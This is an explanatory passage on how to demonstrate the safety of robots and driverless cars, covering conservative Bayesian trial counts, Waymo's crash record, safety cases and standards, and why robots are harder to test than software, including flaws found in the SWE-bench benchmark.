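Engineers often have such reasons. They may have proved that the monitor's program follows its rules, or know that similar monitors have worked for years. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with trials, but normally requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates. When the trials produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape chosen for that distribution, which may contain assumptions nobody can justify.

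Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method that requires less, called conservative Bayesian inference:

1. The engineers name a goal ε for the failure rate, stricter than the limit p that they have to demonstrate.
2. They state how confident they are, before the trials, that the robot meets this goal. This confidence is θ.
3. They also name the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, since even perfect software can't prevent every hardware failure.
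4. The calculation considers every distribution that fits these statements and uses the one least favourable to the robot.

If all n trials pass, the least favourable case is a robot that either fails at exactly the rate ε or fails just more often than p. The confidence that its failure rate is below p is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the mug arm, take a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a goal of 1 in 10,000. The number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence falls quickly as θ rises:

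| Confidence in the goal before the trials | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

The rule of three requires 2,995 trials, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the number here, while strong prior evidence cuts it by almost three-quarters. However, confidence under the rule of three limits the chance that a bad arm would pass the test, while Bayesian confidence is the probability that this arm is good enough.

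A single failure can cancel the reduction in trials that prior confidence allows. If the lowest possible failure rate is one in a million and prior confidence is 90%, one failure raises the requirement from 830 trials to about 7,660, compared with about 4,740 without any prior evidence. In the least favourable case, a good arm is almost perfect, so even one failure suggests that this arm isn't good. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) analyses the same situation for a car that has a fatal crash after a long clean record, and derives how many more miles it must then drive.

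The hard part is justifying θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. Engineers might find such a history for a simple monitor that slows the arm. A new learned policy has almost none, and a team under pressure to release could be tempted to set θ at 90% because the 830 trials this requires fit the schedule.

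### What 271 million driverless miles have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. Its published rates and differences imply roughly these counts:

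| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even for the three most serious crashes, a 95% interval for the underlying count is about 0.6 to 8.8, which means a reduction of 85% to 99% if the figure for human drivers is right. Injury crashes at intersections fell most, from an expected 404 to 15. Rear-end injury crashes fell from 169 to 88 and make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain.

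Waymo's results don't refute Kalra and Paddock, who asked whether a company could drive enough miles before release, because Waymo drove most of these miles as a working taxi service. The clearest results also concern injuries, which are far more common than deaths, and large differences take fewer miles to detect than the 20% improvement in the RAND example.

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. At the national rate in the RAND study, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo's total is just short of the 275 million miles it would need to drive without a death to support a claim that its fatality rate is no higher than the national rate. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles.

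If the true death rate of Waymo's cars is a fifth of the human rate, about 580 million miles would give Waymo an 87% chance of showing that their rate is lower. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles by December 2025. It added more than 90 million in the next six months, and at that pace could reach 580 million in less than two more years. This estimate is rough because the national human rate includes motorways, country roads, heavy trucks and motorcycles.

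**Individual cities and conditions.** Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes, so a record of none is strong evidence. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a related limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

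The 271 million miles cover many versions of the cars' software and hardware. Waymo argues that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that dividing the record would leave too little data in each part. Both points are reasonable, but the record still describes the company's past releases taken together, so it can't show by itself that next month's release is safe.

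### Who made the comparison, and with which drivers

Waymo produced the analysis using methods from its own peer-reviewed papers. It publishes the crash identifiers and mileage, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. American companies have to report such crashes to NHTSA, so it is unlikely that many injury crashes are missing. The choice of human benchmark is more open to disagreement.

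The company started with police records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. Crashes are also more frequent late at night, but the company couldn't adjust for the time of day because the traffic figures are annual averages.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo did not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons are probably slightly unfavourable to its cars.

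Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles can also make a comparison misleading. In 2022, about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles. Dividing crashes by the miles all vehicles drove gives 1.9 per million miles, while dividing crashed vehicles by those miles gives 3.3. A taxi company counts every crash that one of its own cars has, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make its cars look much worse than they are.

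Waymo claims more in its publicity than in its analysis. In September 2026, it announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. That figure is the expected number of injury crashes minus the actual number, so it depends on the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, it would be about 510.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. That makes it the right comparison for judging how a taxi service changes the present risk on the road, but it can't be used to tell whether the software drives better than a sober, attentive person, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with newer cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for all drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars,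 so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

### Releasing a robot without proof

Since a company can't complete these miles before release, it has to limit the harm that an undiscovered fault could do and keep collecting evidence. The simplest way to limit harm is to narrow the operational design domain. The mug arm's makers could sell it only to cafés where trained staff work beside it, and halve its top speed from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second. The lower speed would reduce the arm's stopping distance after the brakes engage from 6.25 cm to about 1.6 cm, and cut the moving gripper's energy to a quarter. The arm might be just as likely to misjudge where a hand is, but the mistake would do less damage.

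Companies can then expand in stages. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to run cars without a specialist at the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first for employees only. It was also driving a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist present. In Houston, it accepted riders from an interest list in February and opened the service to everyone in August, after more than 100,000 people had used it.

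Under the rule of three, if a robot has completed n uses without a serious failure, its serious failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. At that rate, a company could expect three serious failures in the next n uses, or 30 if it ran ten times as many. A mug-arm company should therefore expand slowly at first, unless it has other good evidence that serious failures are rare.

**The safety case.** Somebody has to decide whether all this evidence is enough. A safety case is a structured written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Waymo says it relies on its safety case and a review of each release candidate to decide whether its cars are safe enough, and uses the crash record to check those decisions afterwards. Part of a case for the mug arm might look like this:

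| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor commands a stop before the gripper reaches a hand | millions of software tests, and a proof of the stopping rule | the sensor misses a hand in a dark glove |
| The arm stops when commanded | repeated brake tests at full load and top speed | brakes wear faster than expected |
| Contact at the permitted speed doesn't injure | force measurements on a dummy hand | the arm is holding a broken mug |
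| Staff keep customers out of reach | observation in ten cafés | a busy café leaves the counter unattended |

The third column matters most because an argument can be long and convincing yet rest on a false, unstated assumption. A reviewer who doesn't work for the company is more likely to ask about the broken mug. Engineers can also update the case when they get new information. For example, a report of a worn brake affects one claim and everything that depends on it.

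After release, the company should watch for events that are more common than injuries. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor crashes happen often enough to be tracked over far fewer miles than serious ones, and that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in their rates. The mug-arm company could count how often the monitor stops the arm near a hand. Such counts give early warning, but a falling count doesn't show that rarer, more serious failures are falling too. Zhao and colleagues argue against using the trend in a similar measure, how often safety drivers take over, as proof of safety.

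Crash figures can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school-bus recall of the previous year had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software, and that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

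One incident shows why monitoring has to include the people who help operate the system. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), federal investigators found that the worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, as did five other vehicles. A test of the driving software alone would have missed the worker's error, because the car stopped correctly and asked a sensible question.

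Monitoring is useful only if someone can stop the service. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that regulators revoked the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. It also reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, want operators to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. This makes sense after the San Francisco blackout, because hundreds of cars stalling together can block ambulances, while one stalled car is a nuisance.

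### What standards and laws ask for

Standards for driverless cars mostly require developers to organise their evidence, and let them decide how much testing to do. ISO 34502 (2022) sets out how to derive test scenarios and use them to evaluate safety. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't recognise a person in unusual clothing. It requires developers to look for known and unknown hazardous scenarios, choose an acceptable level of risk, and justify the amount of testing they use to show that they have reached it. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address.

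California's motor-vehicle department proposed minimum test mileages in 2025. A company would have to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before testing without one, and another 50,000 before carrying the public. For heavy vehicles, each stage would require 500,000 miles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77. The mileage requirement can keep out an unprepared company, but it can't establish that a car is as safe as a human driver. The proposal also called for a safety case.

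Safety standards for robot arms take a different approach. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots. Both start with a risk assessment, in which the maker identifies hazards and reduces them through design, guards and protective functions. The maker then has to verify those functions, for instance by measuring stopping distances or contact forces, but neither standard requires measuring how often the robot succeeds at a task such as hanging up a mug.

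Makers commonly use ISO 13849-1 for protective functions. One of its widely used reliability levels requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that by the rule of three would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years, so makers instead calculate the rate from component data and from whether a second circuit takes over when the first fails. This works for relays and brakes, whose failure rates are known from long use, but not for a learned policy that misjudges where a hand is, because no component has failed.

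Humanoid robots don't fit easily into these standards, because cutting the power to a robot that has to balance can make it fall on someone. ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that actively keep their balance, was in development in 2025 to address such hazards.

The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires makers to assess risks and keep technical documentation. An outside body has to assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. A maker could avoid this outside assessment by keeping the mug arm's safety functions in a fixed, rule-based monitor.

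The clearest trial counts come from tests for response robots, which search rubble and handle suspicious objects. NIST developed these tests with ASTM, a standards organisation. In several of the mobility tests, a robot qualifies with no failures in 10 repetitions, one failure in 20, or three failures in 30.

| Rule | What the developer has to provide | Trials or miles it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34502 | scenarios and an evaluation of them | none |
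| ISO 21448 | scenarios and an argument about the remaining risk | none; the developer sets and justifies a target |
| UL 4600 | an argument, in the form of a safety case | none |
| California's 2025 proposal | test miles and an argument | 50,000 or 500,000 miles per stage |
| ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 | a risk assessment and tests of protective functions | none for task success |
| ISO 25785-1 | still in development in 2025 | not settled |
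| EU Machinery Regulation | a risk assessment and technical documentation | none |
| NIST and ASTM response-robot tests | repetitions on a standard course | 10 to 30 |

Ten successes in ten repetitions give 89% confidence that a robot succeeds more than 80% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). This helps a fire service choose a robot that a person will steer through rubble, where a failed attempt usually causes a delay. Ten successful trials are far too few for an arm that works beside people's hands.

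## Comparing robot testing with software testing

Unlike an ordinary computer program, a robot with a learned policy has a body, and its behaviour comes from recordings instead of written rules. To separate the effects of these two differences, the table below also includes learned software, such as a language model that writes code, and a robot that follows a script.

| | Hand-written software | Learned software | Scripted robot | Learned robot |
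|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one test | often a fraction of a second of computing | more computing, from seconds to hours | minutes of robot time, and usually an operator | the same |
| Tests at once | as many as the computers allow | the same, on more expensive computers | one per robot | one per robot |
| Resetting | reload the starting data | reload the starting data | someone puts the objects back | someone puts the objects back |
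| Repeatability | usually exact | close, if testers fix the random choices | varies with contact, light and wear | varies for the same reasons, and the policy may add random choices |
| Who decides what is correct | a specification or a second program | an answer key, a set of tests or a person | a measurement, with a tolerance that engineers choose | a person, or a measurement of the outcome |
| Harm from a failed test | usually none, if the test is isolated | usually none, if the test is isolated | damage or injury | damage or injury, from movements that are harder to predict |

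Testing a robot is slow and can hurt someone, whether the robot follows a script or a learned policy. Learning affects the time and risk of a test less than it affects what engineers can conclude from the result, because it makes correct behaviour harder to define and the effects of a change harder to trace.

### Tests per day

The developers of SQLite, a database program built into many other programs, publish a detailed account of their testing. The program has about 156,000 lines of code, and its tests have 590 times as many. Before each change, a developer typically runs about 304,700 test cases in a few minutes. A larger suite, which exercises every branch of the core code, runs about 2.4 million tests. The developers say a full-coverage run takes less than five minutes on a workstation. They also keep about 16 processor cores busy feeding the database random and malformed inputs. Each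 core checks about 400 cases a second, for a total of roughly 550 million a day.

*The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) describes one of the simplest setups in Google's robot laboratory. Two robots moved identical foam dice from one bin to another about 33,000 times in a little over five months, or at most 220 trials a day (110 per robot). At this pace, they would need almost four years to complete as many trials as a SQLite developer runs before one change.

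The raw counts make the difference look larger than it is, because moving a die involves hundreds of small decisions, while a database test may check only one answer. But engineers can't test those decisions separately on the robot. For example, they can't test how it lets go of a die until it has picked one up.

In testing speed, learned software is much closer to SQLite than to the dice robots. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes running one of the company's models up to 64 times on problems from a set of 500 programming tasks. Running all 500 tasks 64 times would make 32,000 attempts, about as many as the dice robots made in five months. Each attempt takes far more computing than a SQLite test, but thousands can run at once, and unlike the robot trials, they don't need anyone to collect dice. Robot testing is therefore slow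 mostly because robots have physical bodies.

Software testers also use simulation when a test involves the physical world. SQLite must survive a power failure while saving data, but its developers consider it impractical to keep cutting the power to real computers. Instead, a program copies the files partway through an operation, damages the copy in ways typical of a power failure, and checks that the database still opens correctly. This simulation can be quite faithful because the files contain only bits, whereas a simulated mug needs the right friction, weight and shape.

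### Results that drift

The two dice robots used the same software and learned model throughout, so their success rate should have stayed about constant. Bose and Kuang compared earlier periods with the last two weeks. If nothing had changed, nearly all the differences should have been small enough to be due to chance, but only one was. The success rate looked highest in weeks 13 and 14 and lowest in weeks 9 and 10.

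When the researchers shuffled the same trials into random groups, the differences disappeared, so something in the laboratory had changed over time. They don't identify the cause, but they point out that robots get bumped and wear down, changes in light affect the cameras, and battery charge affects motor force. Running more trials would have measured the drift more precisely without removing it.

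A scripted robot would have the same worn parts and work in the same changing light as a robot that learns. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of research on robot testing, lists sensor noise and varying motors among the reasons that robot software in general behaves inconsistently. Learning adds to the inconsistency if the policy starts from random numbers, but engineers can at least record and reuse those numbers.

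### Deciding what counts as correct

SQLite's developers can check many of its answers automatically by comparing them with those of other database programs. One set of tests runs 7.2 million queries on SQLite and four other programs and checks that the answers match. Robot engineers rarely have anything similar. *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that stops 5 centimetres from its destination. No robot stops at exactly the right point, so somebody has to decide how far away is too far.

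Engineers can at least compare a scripted robot's movement with the planned one. Gotlieb, Marijan and Spieker point out in *Testing Industrial Robotic Systems* that when a robot learns its movements, nobody knows the precise expected behaviour in advance. The mug arm could reach the peg from the left or the right, and both would be correct.

The usual solution is to judge the outcome without specifying the movements. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2026) does this for a team of rovers that has to retrieve goods from a hazardous area. Some rovers may get stuck or break down, so the testers can't write out the correct sequence of events beforehand. The team passes if enough rovers arrive by one deadline and enough return with goods by another. The test program chooses its next steps while the rovers are moving.

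Outcome tests still need someone or something to observe the outcome. A developer at one company told Afzal and colleagues that paying an intern to test a robot by hand was cheaper than building a camera system to judge the tests.

### What robot developers say about testing

Afzal and colleagues interviewed 12 people at 11 robotics companies and institutions, then excluded two whose work turned out not to involve robots. Many of the complaints were about working with physical robots. At a company working on driverless vehicles, the test team received tens to hundreds of requests a day, more than it had the robots or time to handle. Another developer described a robot arm that moved unexpectedly and hit a tester's knee. A third developer's team hadn't anticipated that their robot's hardware would produce strange sensor readings at −30°C.

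Other complaints could apply to any software company. Two participants said that sponsors or clients pressed them to deliver quickly and discouraged them from spending time on tests. Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the researchers don't claim they do.

Five of the ten thought that simulation wasn't accurate enough for testing, and one thought simulation was unlikely to reveal the faults that occur in the field. Three of the same researchers had already published evidence against this last opinion in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018). They studied ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, model planes and rovers that runs on more than a million vehicles. They identified 228 faults by searching the project's history for repairs, then read the code, and sometimes ran the faulty version, to work out what conditions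 triggered each fault.

| What the fault needed | Faults, out of 228 |
|---|---|
| specific physical hardware | 10 |
| several events at the same time | 13 |
| something in the surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| a particular configuration of the software | 81 |

The first three groups contain at most 45 faults, since some faults may belong to more than one group. The rest, at least 183 faults or 80%, should appear in a fairly simple simulation. For example, a missing line of code made a drone spin one of its motors when it received the command to release its parachute. A simulated test can find this by sending the command and checking that the motors stay off.

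The project could have added many such tests. Its copter software had about 15,000 lines of code and 35 tests, all of which could run in simulation at ten times normal speed. That is about two tests per thousand lines, compared with more than 600 for SQLite. A simulated flight checks much more than one database test, but probably not 300 times as much.

Timperley and colleagues caution that they studied only one system and that simple faults may be easier to report and repair. A larger limitation for anyone building a learned robot is that their method could find only faults that somebody had repaired by changing the code. It couldn't find failures such as a mug slipping out of a worn gripper or a policy misjudging a transparent handle. Simulators are least reliable at reproducing contact and camera images, so the distrust developers expressed is more reasonable for learned grasping than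 for the code around it. The mug arm's engineers should test the state machine in simulation, under many configurations, and save the real arm for grasping and hanging.

Later evidence suggests that many developers use simulators but don't rely on them alone. *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues) surveyed 82 robotics developers, 85% of whom used simulators in testing, according to The Robot Report. The developers complained about the gap between simulation and reality, results they couldn't reproduce, and the cost of running the simulators.

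Song and colleagues interviewed nine driverless-car specialists, eight of whom described testing in stages, from computer models up to a complete vehicle. Participants still wanted physical tests for hardware behaviour, communication delays and the effects of real sensors. One said that engineers can often represent a rule-based system with explicit models of objects, whereas learned systems increasingly depend on large amounts of sensor data. Simulation is harder for learned systems because the simulator has to produce convincing camera images as well as the positions of the other cars.

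### Retesting after a change

In ordinary software, engineers can often use a tool that records which lines of code each test runs, then rerun only the tests that use the lines they changed. SQLite's developers hardly need to select tests, because they can rerun hundreds of thousands in minutes. They consider a bug fixed only once they have added a test that would detect it. In SQLite's *Documentation Source Text*, they write that testing every branch lets them change one part of the code and be confident they haven't broken another, but that such testing is laborious to maintain.

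Tracing works less well for a scripted robot. Suppose an engineer makes the mug arm pause 8 cm from the peg instead of 10 cm. The code for finding and grasping mugs hasn't changed, so the engineer can reasonably repeat only the trials of carrying and hanging. But a physical effect can connect parts that are separate in the code. If the engineer makes the arm carry mugs faster, the vibration may gradually loosen the camera until the arm misses mugs, even though nobody edited the code that finds them.

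Testers can't trace which behaviors retraining will affect, because it adjusts the same set of numbers for every situation. Adding 50 demonstrations of an occupied peg may also change how the arm grasps an ordinary mug. In the simulated experiment described earlier, further training improved a policy in new scenes but at first made it worse with new objects.

Engineers can't tell which tests to skip for either learned software or learned robots. Software developers can rerun a large part of their tests overnight, but repeating all of a robot's tests is impractical, so the learned robot is harder to test.

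Suppose the mug arm's engineers retrain the policy every month and want to show each time that serious failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. This takes about 3,000 trials without such a failure. At two minutes each, they need

3,000 × 2 / 60 = 100 robot-hours a month, or 1,200 a year

With one arm and an operator who works eight hours a day, the test takes 12.5 working days, more than half of the month. At $20 an hour, the operator costs $24,000 a year, which most companies could afford. The delay is harder to accept. If a serious failure occurs in trial 2,900, the engineers have to retrain the policy and restart the test.

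After a year they have 36,000 trials, but these are spread across twelve different policies, none of which has more than about 3,000.

A software test that passed yesterday and fails today usually points to a fault, but a robot arm can fail a scenario it passed before purely by chance. Suppose the arm succeeds in 95% of trials, and the engineers repeat 100 scenarios once each after a change that had no effect. About five scenarios that passed last time will now fail (100 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 5), and about five that failed will now pass. So the engineers have to compare success rates, not individual results. The engineers also can't compare this month's rate with last month's, because of the drift that Bose and Kuang found. Instead, the engineers have to run the old policy again alongside the new one, which doubles the number of trials needed to test whether the policy has become worse.

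Gotlieb and colleagues describe how makers of industrial robots deal with a shortage of test machines. The manufacturers rank tests by how likely each one is to fail, select as many as fit into the available time, and assign each to a robot and a time slot. Some methods also consider the risk that a test will damage the hardware. The mug arm's engineers could start with the situations in the new demonstrations. Then they could feed stored camera images to the old and new policies and run trials where the proposed movements differ most. If they grouped trials by lighting, the operator would adjust the lamps less often.

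A shorter test misses more faults. With 300 random trials, the engineers will probably notice a new fault that affects 1 in 100 mugs, but they have only a 26% chance of noticing one that affects 1 in 1,000. Choosing the trials instead of drawing them at random can raise or lower these odds, depending on how well they are chosen.

### When chosen scenarios find more than random trials

Software engineers have long debated whether deliberately chosen tests find more faults than random ones. In partition testing, testers divide the possible inputs into groups, such as the equivalence classes described earlier, and try at least one from each. In random testing, they draw inputs from a probability distribution, such as the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario testing resembles partition testing, because each logical scenario forms a group and each concrete scenario is one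 test from it. Driving many miles resembles random testing, because the car meets situations about as often as they occur on the road.

They use a simple mathematical model to compare the two methods. Suppose the robot has one fault, which causes a failure in a share q of real situations. The testers run t tests. If any test reveals the fault, they repair it completely and the risk falls to zero. Otherwise, the risk stays at q. A random test has probability q of revealing the fault, so the expected risk after testing is

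q(1 − q)ᵗ

If each chosen scenario has probability d of revealing the fault, the expected risk after scenario testing is

q(1 − d)ᵗ

The scenarios are better only if d is greater than q. For a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 situations and a budget of 1,000 tests, the results are:

| Tests | Chance that a test reveals the fault | Chance of missing it in 1,000 tests | Expected remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
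| Random | 0.001 | 37% | 1 in 2,700 |
| Well-chosen scenarios | 0.003 | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Badly chosen scenarios | 0.0003 | 74% | 1 in 1,350 |

Experts can choose worse tests than a random draw when they concentrate on unusual situations and the fault is in an ordinary one. Suppose instead that the fault affects only a rare group of mugs that makes up 1% of real use, and that the mug arm's engineers divide the mugs into 20 groups and run 50 trials with each. To affect 1 in 1,000 mugs overall, the fault must cause a failure in 10% of the rare group. Fifty trials with that group have only a 0.5% chance of missing it (0.9⁵⁰).

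Now suppose the fault affects only plain white mugs, which make up half of real use, and causes a failure in 1 in 500 trials with them. Fifty trials with white mugs would have a 90% chance of missing it (0.998⁵⁰). About 500 of 1,000 random trials would involve white mugs, so random testing would have only a 37% chance of missing it. In general, dividing trials equally among n groups is more likely to find the fault than random testing if the faulty group makes up less than 1/n of real use, and less likely if it makes up more.

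The comparison also assumes that every test takes the same amount of time. If an operator needs three times as long to set up a chosen scenario, the arm can run only a third as many tests, so d has to be about three times q for the scenarios to be worthwhile. With cars, the time difference usually favours scenarios, because most miles are uneventful.

The assumption of a perfect repair is more doubtful, as the disputed fix for Waymo's school-bus failures suggests. Suppose one repair in five introduces a new fault as common as the old one. The well-chosen scenarios above lead to a repair 95% of the time, so new faults add 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00019 to the expected risk. This raises the total from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 4,200. Every repair made by retraining a learned policy can affect its other behaviour, so for these policies the faults introduced by repairs could matter more than the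 choice between random and scenario tests.

Nobody knows d for undiscovered faults. Engineers can estimate it roughly by running their scenarios on old versions with known faults, but the next fault may be of a different kind. A sensible team would divide its budget between the two methods, because random trials can find faults that the listed scenarios miss, and scenarios can test situations that would take years to occur by chance.

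### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

The number of faults that testers repair is a poor measure of how much safer they have made a robot. Zhao and colleagues report that over 60% of the faults E. Adams studied in large IBM software systems were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure on average only once in 5,000 years of operation.

Suppose one team repairs a hundred such faults, which together would have caused a failure about once in 50 years. Another team repairs a single fault that would have caused a failure every five years. The second team has prevented ten times as many failures, although the first team's report lists far more repairs. Scenario testing can easily produce a report like the first team's, because it searches for strange combinations and so finds faults that rarely cause failures.

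A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years hardly matters to a single café. But if the company sells 5,000 arms, each such fault will cause about one failure a year somewhere, and a hundred of them will cause about two a week. The company can reasonably leave the faults alone if they only break mugs, especially since any repair could introduce a more common fault, but it should repair them if they injure people's hands. Random testing won't help find a fault this rare, because an arm that handles 100 mugs a day would handle about 180 million in 5,000 years. The engineers would have to search deliberately for dangerous situations or prove that the monitor prevents the injury.

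### Software tests are incomplete lists too

Software engineers, like robot engineers, test only a sample of the possible cases. SQLite's developers concentrated for years on tests that ran every branch of the code, but these tests did not try every input that could reach each branch. In 2014, a new kind of testing program appeared that changes inputs at random and keeps those that make the software do something new. It found many problems in SQLite, including crashes and a few wrong answers.

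Software tests can also be wrong about what is correct. The 500 programming tasks that OpenAI examined make up SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of how well AI systems can program. Each task describes a problem in a real program. The AI system proposes a repair without seeing the tests, and the repair counts as correct only if it passes all of them. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

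- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single problem, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various flaws.

The 59.4% comes from the 138 tasks OpenAI looked at because they were the most likely to have flawed tests, so it doesn't apply to all 500. Even if the other 362 were perfect, 16% of the whole set would be flawed. Three experts had checked each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also describes the benchmark as flawed.

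OpenAI also found that every model it examined could reproduce some of the task descriptions or original repairs, so the models had seen them in training. Testing the models on those tasks is the same mistake as testing the mug arm on the mugs from its demonstrations.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI explained that programmers had written the tests to check one specific change, so they were too strict for judging other solutions. A robot test could have the same flaw if it required the arm to follow a demonstrator's path.

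Software engineers do have an advantage when they discover that their list is incomplete, because they can add a test and run it after every future change with almost no extra time or effort. SQLite has accumulated thousands of regression tests this way. If the mug arm's engineers added 5,000 scenarios and repeated each one ten times to allow for chance, a single run would take 1,667 hours, or more than two months of nonstop testing. The arm's engineers therefore have to keep deciding which old tests to stop running.
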